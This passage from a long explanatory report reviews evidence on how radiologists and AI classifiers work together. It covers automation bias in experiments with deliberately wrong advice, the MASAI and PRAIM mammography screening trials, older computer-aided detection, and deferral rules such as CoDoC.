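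Partial overlap can also do harm. In the paper's model, doctor and classifier each form an estimate by averaging clues. Suppose that a doctor estimates the size of a tumour from ten equally good clues, each with an error variance of 1, and the classifier uses five. Alone, the doctor has an error variance of 1/10, or 0.100. If she treats the classifier's estimate as independent, she gives it a third of the total weight, and every clue they share counts twice:

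| Classifier's clues that the doctor already has | Error variance if she ignores the overlap | Error variance if she allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.102 | 0.091 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.111 | 0.100 |

When the radiologist and the classifier both use four of the same clues, the classifier still uses one that is new to her, but she is slightly less accurate with its predictions than without them.

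The best arrangement therefore depends on the overlap and how good the classifier is. If the overlap is small, even a weak classifier helps. If it is moderate, a weak classifier does harm but a stronger one helps. If it is large, the assisted doctor is never the best choice, and the doctor alone does best until the classifier is good enough to replace her. Amin and colleagues conclude that if classifiers keep improving and doctors do not learn to use them better, the classifier alone will eventually do best at any level of overlap.

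The doctor in their model gives the classifier's evidence full weight, while the radiologists in the experiment gave it about a quarter of that. This limited the damage from double counting, but it also meant they lost much of the benefit of new information. Urging radiologists to trust the classifier more could therefore backfire unless they also learn to allow for the overlap between its evidence and their own. The radiologist in the earlier example reached 67% when the correct answer was 43%. If she had given both pieces of evidence full weight, she would have reached 85%.

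### Which radiologists gain

About 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with the predictions. In 2024, Yu and colleagues used data from 140 of them, covering 15 findings, to look for factors that predicted who would gain. Accuracy without help, years of experience, a specialism in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools all failed to predict it. The effects on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4 on a 100-point error scale. Those who were more accurate without help generally remained more accurate with it, so the predictions did little to narrow the differences between radiologists.

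An analyst can easily conclude by mistake that weaker radiologists gain more from the predictions. A radiologist who does badly on her unaided cases by chance will look like a weak reader, and when she performs at her usual level on the aided cases, the predictions will seem to have helped her. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring skill on one set of cases and improvement on another. When they used the same cases for both, weaker radiologists falsely appeared to gain more.

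Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, took a similar precaution and analysed all 227 radiologists. Their accuracy over the 15 findings rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the predictions. Accuracy was high for everyone because many of these findings are rare. Less accurate radiologists gained slightly more, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The pattern became clearer when Martin also considered how closely each radiologist's confidence matched her accuracy. For example, a radiologist who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of five points. Among radiologists with similar gaps, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.7 percentage points more from the predictions. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose gap was one standard deviation smaller gained 0.5 points more.

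This result is plausible, since people who know how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to take advice. But neither association was statistically significant in a subset of 140 radiologists. The association with confidence also lost significance when Martin used a finer measure that compares confidence with accuracy in ten bands. Both effects are too small to be much use in choosing who should receive predictions.

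### Deliberately wrong advice

The quality of the individual prediction mattered much more than which radiologist received it. Yu and colleagues found that predictions within 20 points of the specialists' probability reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points on average. The very rare predictions that were more than 80 points off increased them by 17 points. The X-rays with such inaccurate predictions may have been unusual in other ways, so other researchers have given doctors deliberately wrong advice, as in the face-matching experiments.

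Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each one, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The approximate shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly were:

| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
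|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but the most experienced group had only five members, and even they gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Health Imaging's *How 'mindlessly' following AI guidance impacts radiologist performance* reports that the researchers think screening mammograms may be especially prone to automation bias because reading them is repetitive.

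These results are consistent with the finding that experience did not predict who gained from a real classifier. When the suggestions were correct, all three groups did about equally well. Experienced radiologists are better at resisting wrong suggestions, but this rarely helps them when the classifier is usually right.

Radiologists often disagree about neighbouring BI-RADS categories even without advice, so not every error after a wrong suggestion was automation bias. In a newer experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, each radiologist read the images with and without advice, at least a month apart. Comparing the two readings can show when advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The researchers changed 30% of the system's recommendations by a single category to keep the errors plausible.

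### Do explanations help?

Many systems come with a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the classifier. In principle, a doctor who sees that the classifier based a diagnosis of pneumonia on the patient's shoulder can reject the diagnosis.

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The participants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases that included chest X-rays. They were right 73% of the time without help, and an ordinary classifier raised their accuracy by about 3 percentage points, or 4 with heatmaps. The researchers also built biased classifiers, including one that predicted pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by about 11 points without heatmaps and 9 with them. The heatmaps for the biased classifiers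 highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis, but the two-point difference was small enough to be chance.

Explanations can also make people more willing to agree with the machine whether or not it is right. Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians advice on chest X-rays, explained either by marking the suspicious area or by showing similar images from earlier patients. Physicians were right more often with the marked area than with the similar images when the advice was correct (93% versus 85%), but not when it was wrong (24% versus 26%). Paul Yi, one of the researchers, says in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* that developers should consider how each form of explanation affects reliance on the advice.

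### Radiologists' use of software over time

Most of these experiments were too short to show whether radiologists learn to use a classifier better. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the software flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. Some still rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all.

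The radiologists may have learned when to trust the software, or they may have become more deferential. Agreement rates cannot distinguish the two because they don't show who was right. Follow-up scans offer only a partial check. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag, both found no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of those clots may never have existed, but others could have dissolved with treatment. Patient mortality did not change after the radiologists began using the software.

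### Changing what people see

If people combine predictions badly, a designer can change which predictions they see and which cases they decide. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this with members of the US public, who judged whether factual statements were true. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, supplied the predictions. The researchers used the answers of 1,501 people to work out which arrangements should do best, then tested five on about 2,000 others:

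| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without predictions | 68.9% |
| People with exact predictions | 72.3% |
| People with predictions at three levels | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people decide the rest without predictions | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o decides confident cases, people decide the rest with predictions | 74.9% |

GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People who saw its predictions were less accurate, but they could improve on its answers when its confidence was low. The best arrangements gave people only those low-confidence cases, and showing them the predictions for these made no significant difference. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much better model from 2026, even the best arrangement would be only negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

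The fact-checking participants also underused the predictions, but for a different reason from the radiologists. They gave about the right weight to the model's evidence but too much to their own. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. Training for people like them should focus on the limits of their own knowledge, whereas the radiologists needed to learn more about how informative the classifier's predictions were. Double counting was probably less of a problem in fact-checking, because people's unaided judgements were only weakly correlated with the model's, while radiologists and their classifier examined the same image.

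Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, for most chest X-rays, either the radiologist or the classifier should decide alone. Rajpurkar worked on their experiment and later, with Topol, proposed dividing cases this way. He told RSNA that the field was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

A hospital could also use a formula to combine the radiologist's unaided probability with the classifier's, as in the calculation that reached an AUC of 0.88. The hospital can use past cases to estimate how much the two overlap, so the radiologist doesn't have to judge it. But a radiologist who knows that a formula will dilute her opinion may exaggerate it to get the result she wants. Agarwal and colleagues leave that problem for future research.

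## Breast cancer screening with software that sorts the scans

Besides giving radiologists a prediction about a scan, as in the chest X-ray experiments, a classifier can help decide how many radiologists read it. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, compared this arrangement with having two radiologists read every scan. With the software, radiologists found 29% more cancers at screening and did 44% less reading, and specificity stayed the same. The trial did not establish that the software reduced cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, although some announcements of the final results in January 2026 credited it with a 12% reduction.

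### One reader or two

In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram and could refer difficult scans to a consensus meeting. The second radiologist could see the first's assessment, as is usual in that part of Sweden.

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what happened in the other group:

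1. Software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers had calibrated the scores so that each would cover about a tenth of examinations.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist saw the score and read the images. If the score was 8 or more, she then read them again with marks on the spots that the software found suspicious.
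4. The software flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the flag was an obvious false alarm.
5. Radiologists made every final decision, and could still call a consensus meeting.

The score first determines how much human attention a scan gets and then serves as advice. A person gives the answer in every case, so this is not deferral.

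An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women shows how well the scores separated them:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One, with marks | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two, with marks | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The 7% of women with a score of 10 had 85% of the cancers that radiologists found. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 scans with a score of 10, compared with one for about every 5,000 scans with scores of 1 to 7. A second reading of the low-scoring scans would have found very little. Dropping it reduced the number of readings to 46,345 in the software group, compared with 83,231 in the control group.

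The table leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed, which the software is worse at picking out. In earlier studies of the same version, only about 45% of the women who developed cancer between screening rounds had scored 10. Under this procedure, most of the cancers that double reading misses would therefore go to a single reader, so the researchers needed to check that the procedure didn't miss more cancers than double reading.

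### Results after two years

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, followed the women for two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the rates:

| | Software group | Control group |
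|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), and it was similar across ages and for dense and non-dense breasts. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that 29% more cancers were detected in the software group. The increase was 20% at the interim analysis (p = 0.052), so the full trial gives firmer evidence of a difference.

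### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if the woman has had her last screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so the fewer a screening programme has, the better.

Interval cancers also have an advantage over detection rates as a measure. Software could raise the detection rate by finding harmless tumours, but this would not prevent any interval cancers.

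Counting interval cancers is a blunt measure, though, because many of them could not have been caught at screening by any reader. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked back at the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 68.9% of cases. If the same share applied in Sweden, a reader who caught every visible cancer would have reduced interval cancers by only about 31%.

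MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the standard one by more than a margin chosen in advance. Researchers often use this design when the new method has some other benefit, in this case less reading. The margin in MASAI was 20% more interval cancers than in the control group. At the control group's rate, that would be about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened.

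The observed ratio of the two rates was 0.88, which is where "12% fewer" comes from. Because the numbers of interval cancers were small, the true ratio could be quite different. A standard approximation for the 95% confidence interval, with a and b as the numbers of interval cancers in the two groups, is:

lower limit = ratio ÷ e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

upper limit = ratio × e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

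With 82 and 93 cancers, the exponential is about 1.35, so the confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, the same limits that Gommers and colleagues report. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper limit is below 1.20, so the software procedure was non-inferior, but only narrowly. By this formula, 84 interval cancers instead of 82 would have raised the upper limit to 1.21.

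The 12% difference accurately describes what happened to these women, but the interval includes 1, so it isn't an established effect of the software. The p-value of 0.41 means that if the two procedures really had the same rate, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. ecancer's article, which came from *The Lancet*, nonetheless says that AI-supported mammography "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, more carefully calls the result nonsignificant.

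A reduction of this size could still be real, but a trial with the same rate of interval cancers would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The software group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than 20 millimetres or otherwise more advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). The difference in aggressive subtypes is the largest in relative terms, at 27%, but the formula gives an interval for the ratio from 0.49 to 1.08, which includes 1, or no difference. It is encouraging that all three counts were lower, but the categories overlap heavily, because a large, aggressive, invasive tumour counts in all three.

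### Extra cancers and overdiagnosis

Screening found 76 more cancers in the software group than in the control group, but the software group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the control group. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, so the 65 extra diagnoses need an explanation.

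Some of the extra cancers may be due to chance. Others may be cancers found early. Women in the control group also had such cancers, but they had not yet caused symptoms and would be found at the next screening or later. The rest would be overdiagnosis, meaning the detection of cancers that would never have troubled the woman. Women with these cancers have surgery and perhaps radiotherapy, and nobody can tell afterwards that they didn't need it.

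The concern is greatest for in situ cancers, which have not spread from where they began in the breast. Low-grade ones may never progress. *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto, 2026) reports that sensitivity for in situ cancer was 90.7% with the software and 91.8% without it. Together with the numbers of interval cancers, these percentages imply that radiologists found 68 in situ cancers in the software group and 45 in the control group. That is about 50% more with the software, yet measured sensitivity did not rise. A missed cancer lowers measured sensitivity only if it is diagnosed later, and in situ cancers seldom cause symptoms that would lead to a diagnosis.

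For the same reason, the increase in overall sensitivity does not prove a benefit. If the software group had found its 76 extra cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Most of the rise from 73.8% to 80.5% therefore comes from the additional detections, which raise sensitivity whether or not those women needed treatment.

Still, the same figures imply that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive. Lund University describes most of the extra cancers as small, invasive and not yet in the lymph nodes. The European panel takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, because doctors want to find invasive cancers at this stage, but some small invasive tumours grow too slowly to matter. The next screening round, which Lång told Allegretto her team plans to study, should help to settle the question. If the software mainly brought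 diagnoses forward, the women screened with it should have fewer cancers left to find in that round.

### Sorting, marks and the radiologist

The software group in MASAI differed from the control group in the number of readers, the visible risk score, the marks and the instruction to recall women with the highest scores. The radiologists also knew which group each scan belonged to, so some may have read more carefully when nobody else would check their work. The trial shows the combined effect of these differences but can't show how much each contributed. To find that out, researchers would need further groups, such as one with sorting but no marks and another with marks but two readers for every scan.

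The researchers expected radiologists to read scans differently when they could see the risk score, and designed the procedure "to take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". A radiologist who knows that a scan is low-risk should be less likely to recall the woman, which reduces false alarms, and one who knows that it is high-risk should be more likely to recall her, which reduces missed cancers. Labels shifted people's thresholds in the same way in the face-matching experiments. Unlike those labels, the risk score carried information, so a shift in threshold could improve accuracy.

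Lång and colleagues cite the unchanged false-positive rate as evidence that the score and marks did not cause harmful automation bias. That rate is reassuring about unnecessary recalls, but it is weaker evidence on whether radiologists too readily dismissed cancers in women with low scores. The interval cancer results make a large effect of that kind unlikely. The team did not run the software on the control group's scans during the trial. Lång told Allegretto that they are now doing so, which will let them compare how radiologists with and without the software performed on scans with similar scores.

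The trial also had no group in which the software decided alone, so it can't show complementarity. The control group combined the readings of two radiologists, which is a more demanding comparison than the single unaided reader in many studies of advice. The interim figures give some idea of what the radiologists contributed. If the software had recalled every woman with a score of 10, that would have been 2,875 women, with nearly 13 false alarms for each of the 208 cancers found. The radiologists found those 208 cancers by recalling 416 of the women, or one false alarm per cancer.

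They also found 36 cancers among women with lower scores. About a quarter of their recalls in that group were for symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump. The software analyzed only the images, so these reports are the trial's closest parallel to Meehl's broken leg.

Using a score of 10 as the threshold does not test the software alone fairly, because a programme that relied only on the software would choose a stricter threshold. Researchers have compared software, radiologists and rules for dividing cases between them on old mammograms, so the results did not affect anyone's care.

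### When radiologists choose whether to use the software

The German study PRAIM was much larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed scans from 461,818 women, read by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every scan, and each could use either the usual viewer or one with AI support from the company Vara. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of the two used the Vara viewer. The research team included people from Vara.

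The software tagged 57% of examinations as "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. It also had a safety net for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. The radiologist first read such an examination without help, and if she judged it clear, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. She could then change her answer or keep it.

Radiologists could see the "normal" tag before they chose a viewer. Some read all the scans tagged normal in the Vara viewer, then switched to their usual viewer for the rest. The usual viewer had better tools for examining a suspicious area and was more convenient at consensus conferences with colleagues who used it. The researchers had not anticipated this, and they call the result "severe selection bias".

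An invented example shows how much this can distort the results. Suppose the software has no effect, and radiologists find no cancers in scans tagged normal and 15 per 1,000 in the others. If 80% of scans in the AI group are tagged normal but only 40% in the control group are, radiologists will find three cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and nine in the control group, so the software will appear to make them miss two-thirds of cancers.

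The real imbalance was smaller, since 59.4% of the AI group and 53.3% of the control group had the tag. Almost all the cancers were in untagged scans, so this difference alone would have given the AI group about 13% fewer cancers. The pairs of radiologists who used the software most may also have differed from the others in skill or caution.

Eisemann and colleagues corrected for both problems by estimating how likely each examination was to be AI-supported, given its tag and the radiologists who read it. They then gave most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way, and least to those that particular radiologists nearly always read with the software or nearly always without. This changed the results a good deal:

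| Per 1,000 women | AI-supported | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, as counted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, as counted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction raised the increase in detection from 8% to 17.6% and turned a clear increase in recalls into a slight decrease. Radiologists found more cancers even without the correction, but the finding that they did so without recalling more women depends on it.

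In one of several checks, the researchers applied the correction to a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. They found a difference of 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%. The correction can only account for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist noticed something odd on an untagged scan and switched viewers to zoom in, a likely cancer moved to the control group for a reason the tag doesn't capture. In MASAI, radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans to read, so their preferences could not affect the comparison.

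PRAIM kept both readers, so any gain came from the tags and alerts, whereas MASAI leaves the source of its gain open. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts, each after judging a scan clear, so the alerts could not influence their first look. They changed their minds on 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or fewer than two false alarms per cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. The 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected may include further cancers, which only follow-up can reveal.

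Overdiagnosis is a greater worry in PRAIM than in MASAI. After correction, detection of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the main form of in situ breast cancer, rose by 68%, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Detection of invasive cancer rose by only 8%, which could be due to chance. The study had no results on interval cancers when it was published in January 2025.

In PRAIM, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on untagged scans without an alert. MASAI counted readings but did not time them. Its 44% reduction in readings probably overstates the time saved, because the eliminated readings were mostly second looks at low-risk scans.

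A paired design avoids the selection problem without random assignment, because readers and software judge the same women. Eisemann and colleagues describe ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study with this design, in which one radiologist plus software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The radiologists did not see the software's results, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026), so the method was closer to pooling separate judgments than to giving radiologists advice.

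### Older computer-aided detection

An earlier generation of software, called computer-aided detection (CAD), had also looked promising. It marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved it in 1998, and within three years a tenth of the country's mammography facilities were using it.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD, the share of cancers they identified rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of women without cancer whom they would have recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. CAD made the radiologists more likely to recall women, but hardly any better at recognising which ones had cancer. Their d′, which measures how well people tell two kinds of case apart, went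 from about 0.50 to 0.51.

CAD also did fairly well in a randomised trial at three English screening centres, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). Most of the 31,057 women had their scans read both by two readers and by one reader with CAD. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, but one reader with CAD recalled slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

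Results in US clinics were worse. Joshua Fenton and colleagues studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which adopted computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. According to NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), these seven facilities recalled 32% more women with CAD and performed 20% more biopsies, with no clear improvement in cancer detection. For every cancer the software marked, radiologists considered about 2,000 false marks. Fenton's team estimated that each additional cancer diagnosis due to CAD came with 156 unnecessary recalls.

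CAD did no better after digital mammography replaced film. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and Buist (2015) examined more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* (2015) reports that sensitivity and specificity did not differ with or without CAD, but that CAD was associated with more diagnoses of DCIS.

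Low prevalence explains much of the gap between the software's results in the test and in the clinic. In the 2003 test, a quarter of the cases had cancer, and the software made 2.8 marks per case. At that rate, it would make 2,800 marks in 1,000 ordinary screening examinations, while only six or seven of the women would have cancer. The English trial took place under ordinary conditions, but it replaced the second reader with CAD, whereas US clinics mostly added CAD to a single reader.

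MASAI's designers took some precautions against the same outcome. They limited the marks to examinations with scores of 8 or more, and the false-positive rate did not rise. The trial also ran within a working screening programme, so its results are much less likely than a laboratory test's to disappear in practice. However, both the old and new software tend to increase the detection of in situ cancers. These often appear as specks of calcium, and Lång and colleagues suspect that current software may still be too sensitive to such specks.

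### Other countries and other software

All the women in the MASAI trial were screened at four sites in southwest Sweden, and radiologists read their scans at a single unit. The trial used one manufacturer's mammography machines and one version of one software product. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, so a clinic with less experienced readers might do worse when only one of them reads a scan. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity, so they can't say whether the software works equally well for different groups. In most US clinics, only one radiologist reads each scan, so the software can't save a second reading there.

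A clinic that adopts the procedure now would probably use newer software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared the trial's version with a later one on Norwegian scans. The later version gave 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening a score of 10, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers, which are the ones radiologists miss at screening.

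Many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University, while England is running its own trial first. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the £10 million study, called EDITH, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. It began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026 and will extend to 30 sites, according to Zhang's Chinese-language report *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). At least one radiologist will still read every scan, and the health service will change its procedure only if the evidence shows that AI-supported reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

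EDITH will cover many more clinics and radiologists than MASAI did. England also invites women every three years, rather than every 18 months to two years as in MASAI, which leaves more time for cancers to appear between rounds. With more of these interval cancers to count, the trial may detect a reduction that MASAI was too small to confirm.

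## Rules that decide which cases go to a clinician

In MASAI, a person gave every final answer, but under deferral the machine gives some of them. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a system from Google, learns from past cases which new ones to send to a clinician. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues tested it on old mammograms and chest X-rays in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a preprint that *Nature Medicine* published in 2023. This retrospective study used decisions radiologists had already made, so CoDoC did not affect any patient's care.

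### How CoDoC sets its score ranges

For each past case, CoDoC needs the classifier's score, the clinician's decision and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result. It doesn't use the image or change the classifier. This helps hospitals, because regulations or commercial secrecy may prevent them from modifying a classifier they have bought.

From these records, CoDoC estimates whether the clinician or the classifier does better at each score. Suppose the classifier calls a mammogram positive at 50 or above, and a scan scores 30. If the classifier decides, the woman gets the all-clear. Sending the scan to a radiologist helps if she catches a cancer and hurts if she recalls a healthy woman:

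advantage of deferring = λ × (share of all cancers caught) − (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy women recalled)

The hospital chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1, according to how much it values sensitivity over specificity. Suppose radiologists reading the scans that score around 30 would catch 5% of all cancers and recall 1% of all healthy women. If λ is 0.5, the advantage of using a radiologist is 2 percentage points, so these scans should go to one. If λ is 0.1, the advantage is −0.4 points and the classifier should decide. For scans that score above 50, CoDoC weighs the false alarms a radiologist would prevent against the cancers she would dismiss.

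A simpler method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the pair that did best on past cases. When those cases include few cancers, many pairs do equally well, and nobody can tell which will work best on new patients. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores, so a single unusual case has less influence. The two methods gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better on a small American one.

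### Mammograms and tuberculosis X-rays

The British test set came from 25,856 women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months of the scan. CoDoC either accepted the classifier's answer or deferred to the usual two readers, with arbitration if needed:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to raise sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
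| CoDoC, set to raise specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The sensitivities look low partly because they count cancers found during the long follow-up that may not have been visible on the scan. In the last row, CoDoC has higher sensitivity and specificity than either the classifier or the readers, and it cuts readings per scan from 2.1 to 0.7. The abstract reports a 25% reduction in false positives, although these specificities imply about 20%.

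The setting that raised sensitivity is less impressive. The researchers count its specificity as no worse than the readers' because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points, which is wide for screening, where the readers' false-positive rate was 3.9%. For every 1,000 women, this setting would find about 0.5 more cancers than the two readers and raise about 10 more false alarms.

CoDoC also did well with another manufacturer's classifier on mammograms from New York. It matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and roughly halved the number of readings. But this test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity could easily be several points higher or lower on new patients.

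For tuberculosis, the researchers used chest X-rays and laboratory sputum tests from 23,954 people in Dhaka, half for training and half for testing. The purpose of the X-rays was to decide who should have the sputum test. All five commercial classifiers outperformed the radiologists, but CoDoC improved on three of them, raising specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points with no significant loss of sensitivity.

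CoDoC didn't improve on the two best classifiers. To find out whether a better rule could have, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test cases themselves. Even with this unfair advantage, it barely beat either classifier. Apparently, there was no range of scores in which the radiologists would do much better than the classifiers. A rule that also used the image or the patient's history might find a group of X-rays on which they would.

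### Learning to defer

CoDoC is an example of a general method called learning to defer. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, give the loss that such a system tries to minimise, which in its simplest form is:

loss = (1 − s) × [machine wrong] + s × ([person wrong] + δ)

Here s is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the machine answers. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and δ is the cost of consulting the person. To minimise the average loss, the system should follow this rule:

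defer if P(machine wrong) > P(person wrong) + δ

Both probabilities are for cases like the one being assigned. A system that sends the clinician every case that is difficult for it doesn't use the second probability, and some of those cases may be even harder for the clinician.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays and sorts them into three bands by the classifier's score. It could employ either of two teams of radiologists, who make different mistakes:

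| Score | X-rays | Classifier's errors | Team A's errors | Team B's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 700 | 7 | 21 | 14 |
| 20–59 | 200 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 60–100 | 100 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 77 | 66 | 89 |

If consulting the radiologists costs nothing, the hospital should send Team A only the cases in the middle band. This leaves 7 + 30 + 10 = 47 errors, fewer than either the classifier or the team would make alone.

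If Team B takes over and the rule stays the same, the number of errors rises to 87, which is more than the classifier makes alone. The hospital should now send only X-rays that score 60 or more, which brings the total to 72 errors. If radiologists' time is scarce, it might not send even those. Team B prevents only five errors per 100 X-rays in that band, so deferral is not worthwhile if δ is above 0.05.

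Real radiologists also differ in accuracy. In *Deep learning for detecting pulmonary tuberculosis via chest radiography* (2021), the sensitivity of nine radiologists in India ranged from 69% to 87%. As a group, they missed more cases than radiologists in the United States but raised fewer false alarms. CoDoC improved on the sensitivity, the specificity or both of every reader whose decisions it had not trained on, but those readers came from the same British screening programme as the ones it had trained on. Using a rule in another country could be riskier.

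### Referring uncertain mammograms

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a simpler rule with two thresholds. The software cleared scans with low scores, flagged those with high scores as suspicious and referred everything in between to a radiologist. These are the results for two German screening sites that had played no part in the software's training:

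| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly cleared by software |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Software alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, fewest false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, fewest missed cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The software was less accurate than the average radiologist overall, but more accurate on the scans it was confident about. The main setting therefore outperformed both the software alone and the average radiologist alone.

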